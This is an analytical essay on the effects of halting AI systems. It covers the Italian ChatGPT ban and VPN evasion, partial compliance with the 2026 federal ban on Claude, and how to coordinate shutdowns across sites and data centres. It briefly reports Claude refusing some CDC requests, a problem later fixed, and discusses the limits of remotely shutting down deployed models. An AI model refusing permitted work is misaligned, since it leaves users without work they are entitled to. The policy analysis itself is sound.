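Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how Italian users' activity changed from before the ban to after it, then subtracted the change among the other users over the same days. According to the abstract, Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

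The 50% fall in output was a fall in releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and it appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profiles. On a given day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained roughly 960 such Italians, so the fall amounts to about 23 fewer cases of someone publishing a release over two days. Because these numbers are so small, the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to about 90%. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.

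Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably spent the two days finding ways around the block. Some releases may also have been delayed. There was no catch-up burst of releases later, but a burst that small would have been hard to detect.

The same economists replaced this paper a year later with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. This time they recorded whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. About 23% did, and the ban did not significantly change this share for Italian users as a whole.

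Beneath the average, the results depended on experience, which the economists judged by the age of a user's account:

- **Newer users** (accounts from 2017 onwards) became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect was largest two days after the ban and then shrank.
- **Longer-standing users** showed no significant change in overall output but closed fewer issues, meaning that they marked fewer bugs and tasks as resolved. When the economists compared people working on the same project, the output of these users did fall, by about a fifth.

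The gain in accepted changes among newer users is the most reliable of these results. The others become weaker or uncertain after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, or depend on the choice of comparison.

To explain why beginners did better without ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky point to evidence that it was often wrong about code at the time. In a test with 517 programming questions, 52% of its answers were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners are presumably less likely than experts to notice a wrong answer and take longer to repair the damage. The economists also allow that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. Either way, the result applies to ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023. Later models write code much more reliably, so a halt today could easily have the opposite effect on beginners.

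The study's estimate may understate the loss to an individual user for two reasons. GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built specifically for writing code, stayed available throughout, so programmers still had another AI tool. The averages also include everyone on GitHub, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT. If one programmer in five used it, a 1% fall across all programmers would mean a 5% fall among those who lost access.

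#### Getting around the block

Users could evade the Italian block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their internet traffic appear to come from another country, or with Tor, a free network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. In both papers, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how interested Italians would have been in these tools without the ban.

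On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, the share of Google searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than expected on Google's relative scale. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are harder to block because they aren't publicly listed as entry points, was about 9% higher over the same week. Use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

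Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret the fading searches as a sign that people had found a way in and stopped looking. They may be right, but searches would also fade if people gave up, and they had no daily data on actual VPN use to show which happened. The increase in Tor bridges lasted all week, which supports their view, but only a fairly technical minority uses Tor.

People who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT lost little more than the time it took to set it up. But OpenAI was still processing their data, so they did not get whatever protection the Garante had meant to give them.

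#### Analysts and investors

Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so people in large organisations probably lost more than freelance programmers did. The research on financial analysts is consistent with this.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, so that anything that happened to a company affected both groups. Measures that detect AI-generated text showed that analysts in Italy used AI less in their reports during the ban. Such measures make many mistakes about single documents, but they can still detect a change across a large group as long as their error rate stays about the same. The analysts in Italy also issued fewer earnings forecasts. The effects were stronger among those whose earlier reports looked more AI-generated, as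 one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

The harm went beyond the analysts to investors, who were not the target of the order about personal data. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, which usually means that some traders know much more than others. Bertomeu and colleagues found in a 2023 working paper that this gap widened less for companies with more foreign shareholders, who still had ChatGPT.

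The working paper also reports that Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up lost about 9% of their share value over the four weeks of the ban, relative to less exposed companies and to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and younger companies lost the most. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change.

Lost work can't explain a fall of 9%. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, one month's profit is about 0.6% of its value, so even a company that earned nothing during the ban should have lost far less than 9%. Investors must have been reacting to something that would last longer than a month, unless the estimate reflects another difference between the companies. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and they suggest that the ban had shaken confidence in the long-run prospects of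 such companies in Italy. If so, most of the shareholders' losses came from what the order led investors to expect about future regulation, and ending the order did not reverse those losses.

#### Why the studies disagree

Bertomeu and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the first GitHub study mainly to VPNs, because many open-source contributors are self-employed or work for small firms with few restrictions. The tasks matter too, since analysts read and write a great deal of text, which ChatGPT already handled well in 2023, while its code was often wrong. The GitHub studies also covered only the first days of the ban, whereas the analysts went without ChatGPT for four weeks.

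A further reason may be that programmers had a better substitute, Copilot, than analysts did. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Google's Bard as still accessible in Italy during the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues report that Bard was unavailable in Europe until 13 July 2023, and they are probably right, since they give a launch date. If so, analysts had at least one fewer chatbot to turn to than Kreitmeir and Raschky assumed.

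### When the risk moves with the users

Substitutes reduce what users lose, but they can also defeat the purpose of the order. Suppose that a share d of the original use moves to a substitute and the rest stops. Let r be the risk of the substitute relative to the original for the same amount of use, so that r = 0.5 means half as risky. The risk that remains is d × r of what there was before, and the order removes

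1 − d·r

of the original risk. Two invented cases show how much depends on the substitute. If 60% of use moves to a model that is half as risky, the order removes 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, or 70% of the risk. If 80% of use moves to a model that is one and a half times as risky, the result is 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2, and the order has raised the risk by 20%. An order makes things worse whenever r is greater than 1/d.

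If a further share e of use evades the order and continues on the original system, for example through a VPN, the reduction is only 1 − e − d·r. With e at 20%, the reduction in the first case above is 50% instead of 70%.

The value of r depends on the risk being measured, and it can exceed 1 even when the substitute model is just as good. The hospital group presumably has a contract with its provider that governs what happens to patients' notes. A nurse who pastes the same notes into a free chatbot on a private account has no such contract, so the risk to patients' privacy goes up even if the chatbot is no more likely to make a mistake.

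Displacement may be smaller than feared, because a little friction stops many people. Someone who uses a chatbot to settle arguments at dinner won't necessarily install a VPN or open a new account when it is shut down. The Italian evidence gives this some support. If the text detectors are right, AI use among analysts in Italy fell, even though they had good professional reasons to look for an alternative.

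But friction mostly stops casual users, who may not be the ones creating the risk. Suppose 90 of 100 users are casual and create 1 unit of risk each, while the other 10 are determined and create 20 units each. If an order stops all the casual users and all the determined ones move to an equally risky substitute, use falls by 90%, but risk falls by only 31%, from 290 units to 200. The formula gives the right answer only if d is the share of the risk that moves, which is 69% here, rather than the share of users.

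For this reason, friction probably works much better for some orders than for others. In Italy, the risk to personal data was spread fairly evenly over everyone who used ChatGPT, so every casual user who gave up reduced that risk. The US order against Fable 5 was about cyberattacks, where nearly all the risk comes from a few skilled and motivated people, who are the least likely to give up because one model is shut down.

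Displacement also tends to grow as a halt goes on. People willing to wait a week won't wait three months, and other companies have time to notice the demand. Maurizio, interviewed by Ad Age about the ban's effect on Italian advertising agencies, feared that an unregulated secondary market in models like ChatGPT would emerge if the ban lasted too long. It lasted four weeks, which was too short to test his prediction. If he was right, d rises over time and the benefit of an order shrinks, while the daily loss from obeying it also shrinks for people who have old skills to recover.

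For a government, the best substitute meets most of users' needs and carries little of the risk. Whether Anthropic's older models were such a substitute for Fable 5 depends on who was right about the Amazon report. If officials were right, r was small and moving users to the older models was nearly harmless. If Anthropic was right, r was close to 1 for the technique that had alarmed officials, and anyone who wanted to use it could have switched to an older model.

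## When some sites stop and others keep running

When each site has to carry out a shutdown order itself, some can easily keep using the system after others have stopped. This couldn't happen with Fable 5, because Anthropic ended access for everybody on its own servers. The US federal ban on Claude in February 2026 is a well-documented example. The Treasury's staff lost Claude within about a week, while the military was reportedly still using it seven months later.

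### Why a site keeps running

An inspector who finds a site still running can't tell from that alone why it hasn't stopped. It could be running for at least five reasons, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

A site may keep running because it is exempt. Its operators are then obeying the order, and only whoever issued the order can change that outcome, by narrowing the exemption or giving it an end date.

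A site may keep running because its operators haven't heard about the order. Bigger penalties don't help in that case, because people can't be deterred from breaking an order they don't know about. Requiring every site to acknowledge the order helps, because officials can then see which sites to follow up with. Some outside vendors probably didn't know about the DHS order against DeepSeek, because it stayed unpublished for nearly three months.

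A site may keep running the system without knowing it, because the system is inside another product. A hospital manager can read the order, agree with it and report in good faith that the hospital doesn't use the model, while a supplier's search tool sends queries to the model all day. To prevent this, operators need a list of which products contain which models, and suppliers have to contribute to it. Operators need the list before an order arrives, since compiling it can take longer than the order allows.

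A site that keeps running may be unable to stop safely. Pressing its staff harder makes this worse, because they must then either disobey or stop unsafely. They need time and a working fallback.

Finally, the people in charge may choose to keep the site running, perhaps because they expect the order to lapse before anyone checks. Inspections and penalties are the natural remedy for this, but do little for a site with one of the other four problems.

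A site's reason for staying on can also change over time. Suppose an operator has six months to replace a system and does nothing for five. It keeps running until the deadline because it is exempt, and then because it can't stop safely. By then an official will find it hard to tell whether the operator was unlucky or never meant to comply.

### The chance that every site stops

Suppose an order applies to 50 sites, and each complies with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is

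0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. The expected number of sites still running is 50 × 0.02 = 1. There is a 37% chance that exactly one goes on and a 26% chance that two or more do. For a 90% chance of a complete stop, each site would have to comply with probability 0.998, so the failure rate would have to fall from one site in 50 to about one in 475.

Sites rarely fail independently. Suppose all 50 sites get the model through one shared platform whose off switch works 98% of the time. All the sites will then stop in 98% of cases, and none will stop in the rest. Shared managers have a similar but weaker effect. If five managers run ten sites each, and each independently complies with probability 0.98, the chance of a complete stop is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, but each manager who doesn't comply leaves ten sites running.

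On average, one site keeps running in all three versions. If the harm is proportional to the number of sites running, linking the sites doesn't change the average harm. But if one running site is enough to cause the harm, for example because attackers need only one working copy, a 98% chance of a complete stop is far better than a 36% chance.

The calculation also treats all sites as equal, which is probably too optimistic. The site that uses a system most tends to find it hardest to stop. If one of 50 sites does half the work, it could be the only one to keep running. In that case 98% of the sites would have complied, but use would have fallen by only half.

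### The federal ban on Claude

#### A dispute over contract terms

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the episode in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop them. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

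No malfunction prompted the ban. The government later conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The absence of a malfunction probably affected compliance. Staff who have to switch off a machine that has just injured someone can see why, but Claude worked as well after the order as before, so its users had no safety reason of their own to stop using it.

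At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted a message on Truth Social directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Department of Defense, but named no others. He did so because military platforms already had the technology built in, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*.

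A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately, and said that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

It is hard to see how everyone could have obeyed both parts of Hegseth's announcement. The software company Palantir operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and Claude was embedded in Maven, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. If Palantir had taken Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic literally, it would have cut ties that evening, and the military might have lost the tool that Hegseth had just given it six months to replace. Government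 lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

#### The agencies that stopped within days

Judge Lin had to decide which agencies had actually carried out the President's order, and her findings amount to a map of partial compliance.

| Response to the order | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Ordered an end to use, most within hours | Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Federal Housing Finance Agency, Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
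| Took steps that the court did not consider final | Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA |
| Set a 180-day period for removal | Department of Defense |

Some other agencies took no relevant action. Some of them may never have used Claude, so their inaction isn't necessarily disobedience. In trying to prove that Anthropic had lost less than it claimed, the government itself argued that the record didn't show every agency complying at once.

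Some of the speed came from shared software. The General Services Administration runs USAi, a platform that gives other agencies access to AI models, and on 27 February it announced that it was suspending all Anthropic models there. This worked like the single off switch in the 50-site example. Agencies that used Claude elsewhere had to act on their own. Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks for all users, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause funded work that relied on Anthropic's models.

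Agencies also understood the order differently. The Treasury announced it was "terminating" all use, while Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance is received". Health and Human Services announced it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An operator would ideally do that work before setting a shutdown date.

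Many companies outside the government went further than they had to, or considered doing so. Before any court had acted, defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members had "no clear guidance" on what to do when their products contained work that Claude had helped to produce. Removing a model from a company's software is easier than removing the work it has already contributed to a finished program.

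On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation that followed it. The ban had lasted 27 days for civilian agencies. The injunction let them return to Claude but didn't require them to, and the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers by lawful means.

#### The Pentagon's six months

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, a period that would have ended on 1 September. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August.

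The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the order. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* relayed a Washington Post report that Claude, inside Maven, was helping to provide targets and rank them by priority in the campaign. Two of the newspaper's sources said the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready. Although the President had just ordered agencies to stop using Claude, this use fell within the phase-out. The military was an exempt site because it couldn't stop quickly.

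BBC sources said analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. The sources said officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

Anthropic could not have stopped this use remotely. The government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once the military has installed it on its systems. The Pentagon had at first justified the designation partly by the risk that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation. Because Anthropic had no such control, it also could not carry out the shutdown the government ordered.

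Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, as Scientific American reported. This gave the military a substitute on paper. OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then added the limits on surveillance that Anthropic had asked for. If those limits hold, the ban moved the military to a provider with one of the restrictions that caused the dispute.

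The contract with OpenAI did not remove Claude from Maven. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play" and that removing them "can be painful". A former senior defence official recalled concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said depending on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company supplied it.

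The Pentagon also adopted a new Anthropic product, Mythos, during the phase-out. April news reports cited by the district court indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In practice, this exempted the product that officials valued most.

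#### The missed deadline

The six months ended on 27 August with the work unfinished. Two weeks later, Michael estimated that about 90% of the move was complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said Palantir had moved all of the Maven work "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September.

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon was still using Claude the previous week, in research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. One said employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

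These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because if 10% of the work remained in September, some people would still have been using Claude at the end of the month. They are harder to reconcile on Maven, which BBC sources named as a place where the military used Claude. The BBC's report doesn't date that use precisely, so it can't settle whether Michael was right. Almost all the sources were anonymous, and Michael had an obvious interest in showing that the move was going well.

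Michael also said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. There is little other evidence about users. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, which didn't allow staff to build agents or connect AI to their inboxes. Claude had never been on that platform, because the talks that broke down were about putting it there. The remark is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the replacements, but it suggests that some staff have a strong reason to work on private accounts, which the ban doesn't cover.

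The Pentagon hasn't explained the delay, as far as the BBC could establish. The most likely cause seems to be the difficulty of removing Claude during a war, and Kahn also concluded that removal is difficult. The delay could also be deliberate, but there is no direct evidence of that.

It is also unclear whether the stop is complete. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". Freedom Bunker, which reposted the exchange, is a weak source, but if the quote is accurate, Michael did not rule out other uses, and his answer would be consistent with continued use of Mythos for cyber defence.

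#### Two courts and two designations

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Judge Lin's case covered only one of the designations. On 27 August, the day the six months ended, she ruled that this designation was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which DHS also used against DeepSeek. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend it and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of what Anthropic said in public. The courts therefore disagree about his motive, but neither attributes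 the designation to a malfunction.

Continued use of Claude became evidence in both courts. Judge Lin thought that a government that really feared sabotage would not have pursued a new contract and then worked with Anthropic on Mythos. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court was unpersuaded by such arguments and described the continued work as limited, a description the law firm disputes. A site that keeps running, even with permission, can thus weaken the legal case for stopping the others.

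The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from defence contract work, while the California ruling still protects Anthropic from the broader restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some contractors may have to find and report every direct or indirect use of Claude in government work, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether these requirements extend to a contractor's own office administration will depend on the case.

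The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will presumably remain free to buy AI from other companies.

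### When a partial stop helps and when it hurts

A partial stop is often better than none. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads in 2025 left installed copies working, so it didn't stop existing users from sending data. But it put fewer people at risk by preventing new installations, and nobody was worse off because other people didn't have the app.

A ban on new downloads reduces an app's use gradually. Suppose an app has a million users and gains 10,000 a day. On the first day, the ban makes use about 1% lower than it would have been. After 60 days, the app has a million users instead of 1.6 million, a reduction of 37.5%. A full shutdown would take effect on the first day, but it would also cut off the million people who already use the app.

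The ban on Claude was mostly like this too. If the aim was to stop depending on a supplier that the Pentagon distrusted, each system that switched to another model was progress, even if the others hadn't switched.

Other systems become more dangerous when only some sites stop than when all of them do. Suppose a hospital group's AI model marks each discharge letter as urgent or routine, and software at the local clinics sorts the letters by this mark. The sorting works while all the hospitals use the model, and if they all stop, the clinics notice and read every letter. But if only half stop, unmarked letters arrive among the marked ones, and the software may file the unmarked ones as routine. Urgent patients then wait, although neither the hospitals nor the clinics have done anything wrong. Plants joined by a pipeline or a power line can have the same kind of problem.

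A simple formula covers both cases. If k of n sites are still running, let

Harm = h·k + m·k·(n − k).

The first term adds harm h for each running site. The second adds m for each pair of one running site and one stopped site, so it is zero when all sites are running or all are stopped. If m is zero, harm falls steadily as sites stop. If m is positive, a partial stop does more harm than no stop when k, the number of running sites, is greater than h/m.

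With 50 sites, h = 1 and m = 0.1, the harm is 50 when every site is running and 87.5 when half have stopped. It falls back to 50 only when ten sites are still running. An order that 80% of the sites obey therefore leaves the harm unchanged, and one that 60% obey increases it.

Linking the sites to a single switch reduces the expected harm here because the sites are never in different states. The expected harm is 5.8 if each site complies independently with probability 0.98, and 1 if a single switch works 98% of the time. This goes against the usual advice to avoid a single point of failure, and it applies only if the switch stops the sites safely.

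The trading firm Knight Capital is a useful comparison from outside AI. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's staff were installing new code in July 2012 on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

The new code reused a flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. When trading opened on 1 August, flagged orders triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg was supposed to keep sending small orders to the market until it had filled the customer's order. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, so the eighth server kept sending orders without limit.

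While trading continued, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Power Peg then processed the flagged orders on those servers too. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

After the removal, all eight servers were running the same old code, but the losses grew because that code didn't match the orders, which still arrived with the flag. Knight needed to stop the flagged orders before changing anything on the servers. In the hospital example, the equivalent is to tell the clinics, before the first hospital switches the model off, to ignore the marks and read every letter.

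## Coordinating a halt across regional plants

Plants in different regions can depend on one another. They often share customers, so when one plant makes less, its orders go to the others. They may also buy parts from the same supplier, call on the same few specialists for repairs and draw power from the same grid. Some of these links cause trouble only during a halt, which makes them easy to overlook beforehand.

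A company that has to halt an AI system at several plants can switch it off everywhere at once (a simultaneous stop) or one plant at a time (a sequential stop). In a sequential stop, each plant normally gets the repaired system back before the next one switches it off. An official who sets a single deadline for every site has in effect chosen a simultaneous stop, perhaps without comparing the two.

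### Three plants and one scheduler

Suppose three plants share an AI scheduler, a program that decides what each machine makes and when. Each plant can make 100 units a day with the scheduler and 70 when staff plan the work by hand. Customers in each region want 90 units a day, or 270 in total. Engineers then find a fault in the scheduler that takes five days to repair at each plant.

If all three plants halt the AI system together, they make 210 units a day, 60 short of demand. If they halt it one at a time, they make 70 + 100 + 100 = 270 units a day, which is exactly enough, provided that each plant still using the system can send its 10 spare units to the region that is short. But halting one at a time takes 15 days instead of five, and the plants waiting their turn keep running with the fault. Two do so for the first five days and one for the next five, a total of 15 plant-days.

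| | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Time until every plant has the repair | 5 days | 15 days |
| Total shortfall if goods can move between regions | 300 units | 0 |
| Total shortfall if they can't | 300 units | 300 units |
| Plant-days with the faulty scheduler | 0 | 15 |

If goods can't move between regions, the company would accept the extra risk of halting the plants in sequence without gaining any output. The region whose plant has stopped would be 20 units short every day for 15 days, which again comes to 300 units, while the other two plants would have spare capacity they couldn't use.

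If goods can move, the company is choosing between losing 300 units by stopping every plant at once and accepting 15 plant-days of exposure to the fault by stopping them one at a time. A simultaneous stop is better when the expected harm from a plant-day with the fault is greater than the value of 20 units. If the fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident on any plant-day, a simultaneous stop is better when the accident would do more harm than 20,000 units are worth. Stopping one plant at a time is therefore clearly better for a fault that occasionally produces a wasteful schedule, while stopping them all at once is probably better for a fault that could kill somebody.

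This assumes there are enough technicians to repair three plants at once. With only one crew, the plants come back one by one even if they all stop together. They fall short of demand by 60 units a day for the first five days and 30 a day for the next five, then meet it. The total shortfall is 450 units, which raises the threshold from 20 units to 30. A shortage of technicians is therefore a reason to stop the plants in sequence.

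Manual work can run into the same shortage. For example, each plant might make 70 units a day with experienced planners borrowed from the other two, but only 60 without them. When all three stop together, no plant has planners to lend, and the combined daily shortfall is 90 units instead of 60. A company that tests its fallback at one plant at a time won't discover this.

The company's stock is a reason to stop all the plants at once. With 100 units in a warehouse in each region, the company could supply every customer through a five-day halt at all of them.

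A sequential stop also has to accomplish something at each plant. While the company is still looking for a repair, taking turns leaves two of the three plants running with the fault at all times. The company might still stop one plant first as a trial, to find out whether its staff can make 70 units by hand. If they are out of practice and make only 50, the other two plants can cover part of the gap.

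Two kinds of fault make a sequence unwise even when its threshold looks comfortable. A fault that an attacker could exploit may become more dangerous once the first plant stops, because the attacker can infer from the stop that there is something to find. And if the plants rely on each other's output, stopping some of them can do more harm than stopping all or none, as with the hospitals' urgency marks. In this example, someone must at least set one plant's capacity to 70 units in the scheduler, or it will keep sending that plant orders for 90.

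### Cutting off a supplier that everyone needs

The plants can make 210 units a day by hand only if parts keep arriving. Suppose the parts supplier uses the same scheduler and, without it, can supply enough parts for only 180 units a day. An order that also covers the supplier raises the daily shortfall from 60 units to 90, even though every plant's fallback works as planned.

Something like this happened to the Texas power grid in February 2021, though AI was not involved. Severe cold disabled so many power stations that, for more than two days, the state's grid operator was without an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half its record winter demand. Operators must keep supply and demand in constant balance or risk a grid collapse, so they ordered cuts to customers' power. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the final report by the federal energy regulator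 and the grid's reliability standards body, puts the ordered cuts in Texas and neighbouring states at a combined 23,418 MW, the most in US history.

Some of those cuts hit the gas industry, which fuels many of the power stations. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), most of the gas production and processing facilities surveyed were not listed as critical customers or otherwise protected from the cuts. The cuts therefore "partially contributed" to the fall in gas production. The investigators couldn't establish how much the cuts contributed, because the weather was also knocking out power to gas facilities.

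Suppose that every megawatt the operators cut also costs them g megawatts of generation through lost gas. The net relief is then 1 − g for each megawatt cut, and closing a gap of N megawatts takes cuts of

N / (1 − g).

If g is 0.2, a gap of 1,000 MW takes 1,250 MW of cuts. If g is 1 or more, cutting power never closes the gap. Nobody knows the value for Texas, but the operators kept the grid from collapsing, so it was presumably well below 1. They weren't wrong to order cuts, but it was a mistake that no one had earlier made a proper list of the customers whose power supply the power stations depended on.

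Operators normally rotate such power cuts among districts, a kind of sequential stop, so that nobody goes without for long. In Texas they struggled to do this, and some people had no power for as long as four days. FERC and NERC report that more than 4.5 million people in the state lost power and at least 210 died, most from causes connected with the outages. But the weather also brought down power lines, so the ordered cuts did not cause all of this harm.

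### When data centres leave the grid together

A sudden drop in demand can also disrupt a grid. Power stations then produce more electricity than customers use, which pushes the frequency of the current above its normal 60 hertz and raises the voltage. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but much less for the sudden loss of large customers.

NERC's *Incident Review* describes a sudden loss of electricity demand on 10 July 2024 in an area of northern Virginia with many data centres. A protective device failed on a high-voltage line at about 7 p.m. The line's controls tried repeatedly to switch it back on, and the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

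Many data centres have a control that counts voltage dips and typically moves the building to its own backup power after three within a minute. The building then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment, without the power company disconnecting it, and stayed off for hours.

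In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counts roughly 60 separate connections that lost load, none larger than 85 MW. Losing any one of them would not have disrupted the grid. They stopped together, without anyone ordering or planning it, because their owners had chosen similar settings that were each sensible for protecting one building.

The consequences were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators brought it down by switching off some equipment that was raising it.

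A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reports that data centres drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected shortly after a single line failed. The loss of the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (These figures add up to more than the 3,779 MW fall in PJM's total demand, and PJM doesn't explain the difference.) PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes and saw no significant effect on reliability. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) names the data centres' sensitivity to brief voltage changes as the likely cause.

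The second wave is a bad sign for anyone planning a large stop because it shows that some data centres leaving the grid can make others leave too. NERC warned in 2025 that data centres were growing faster than the power stations and lines to serve them, "resulting in lower system stability", as quoted in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On 16 July 2026, the federal regulator told NERC to write binding standards for such customers and submit the first by the end of the year. But PJM says rules on how well data centres must tolerate voltage dips will probably not come before 2027.

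Switching off an AI model disrupts the power grid less than disconnecting a data centre, because the cooling keeps running, idle processors still draw some power, and the provider can give them other work. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its older models stayed on, and customers who went back to them presumably kept many of the same machines busy. This shift to other models helps the grid, although it can defeat the purpose of a shutdown order.

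An order covering all of a provider's models would be riskier, as would one that required the provider to power down its buildings. Suppose a group of data centres in one region draws 3,000 MW when working and 1,200 MW when idle. If all the work stops in the same second, the grid loses 1,800 MW of demand, somewhat more than it lost in July 2024. If the provider winds the work down over an hour, demand falls by 30 MW a minute, and power stations can reduce their output to match. An extra hour of operation matters little for most faults that could lead to an order, so an abrupt stop would usually be a poor choice. It could still be the right one if the model was in the middle of an attack.

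The harm from an abrupt stop also depends on where the data centres are. If the same 1,800 MW were spread over several regions, the stop would disturb the voltage in each much less. Frequency would rise further on a small, isolated grid than on a large one.

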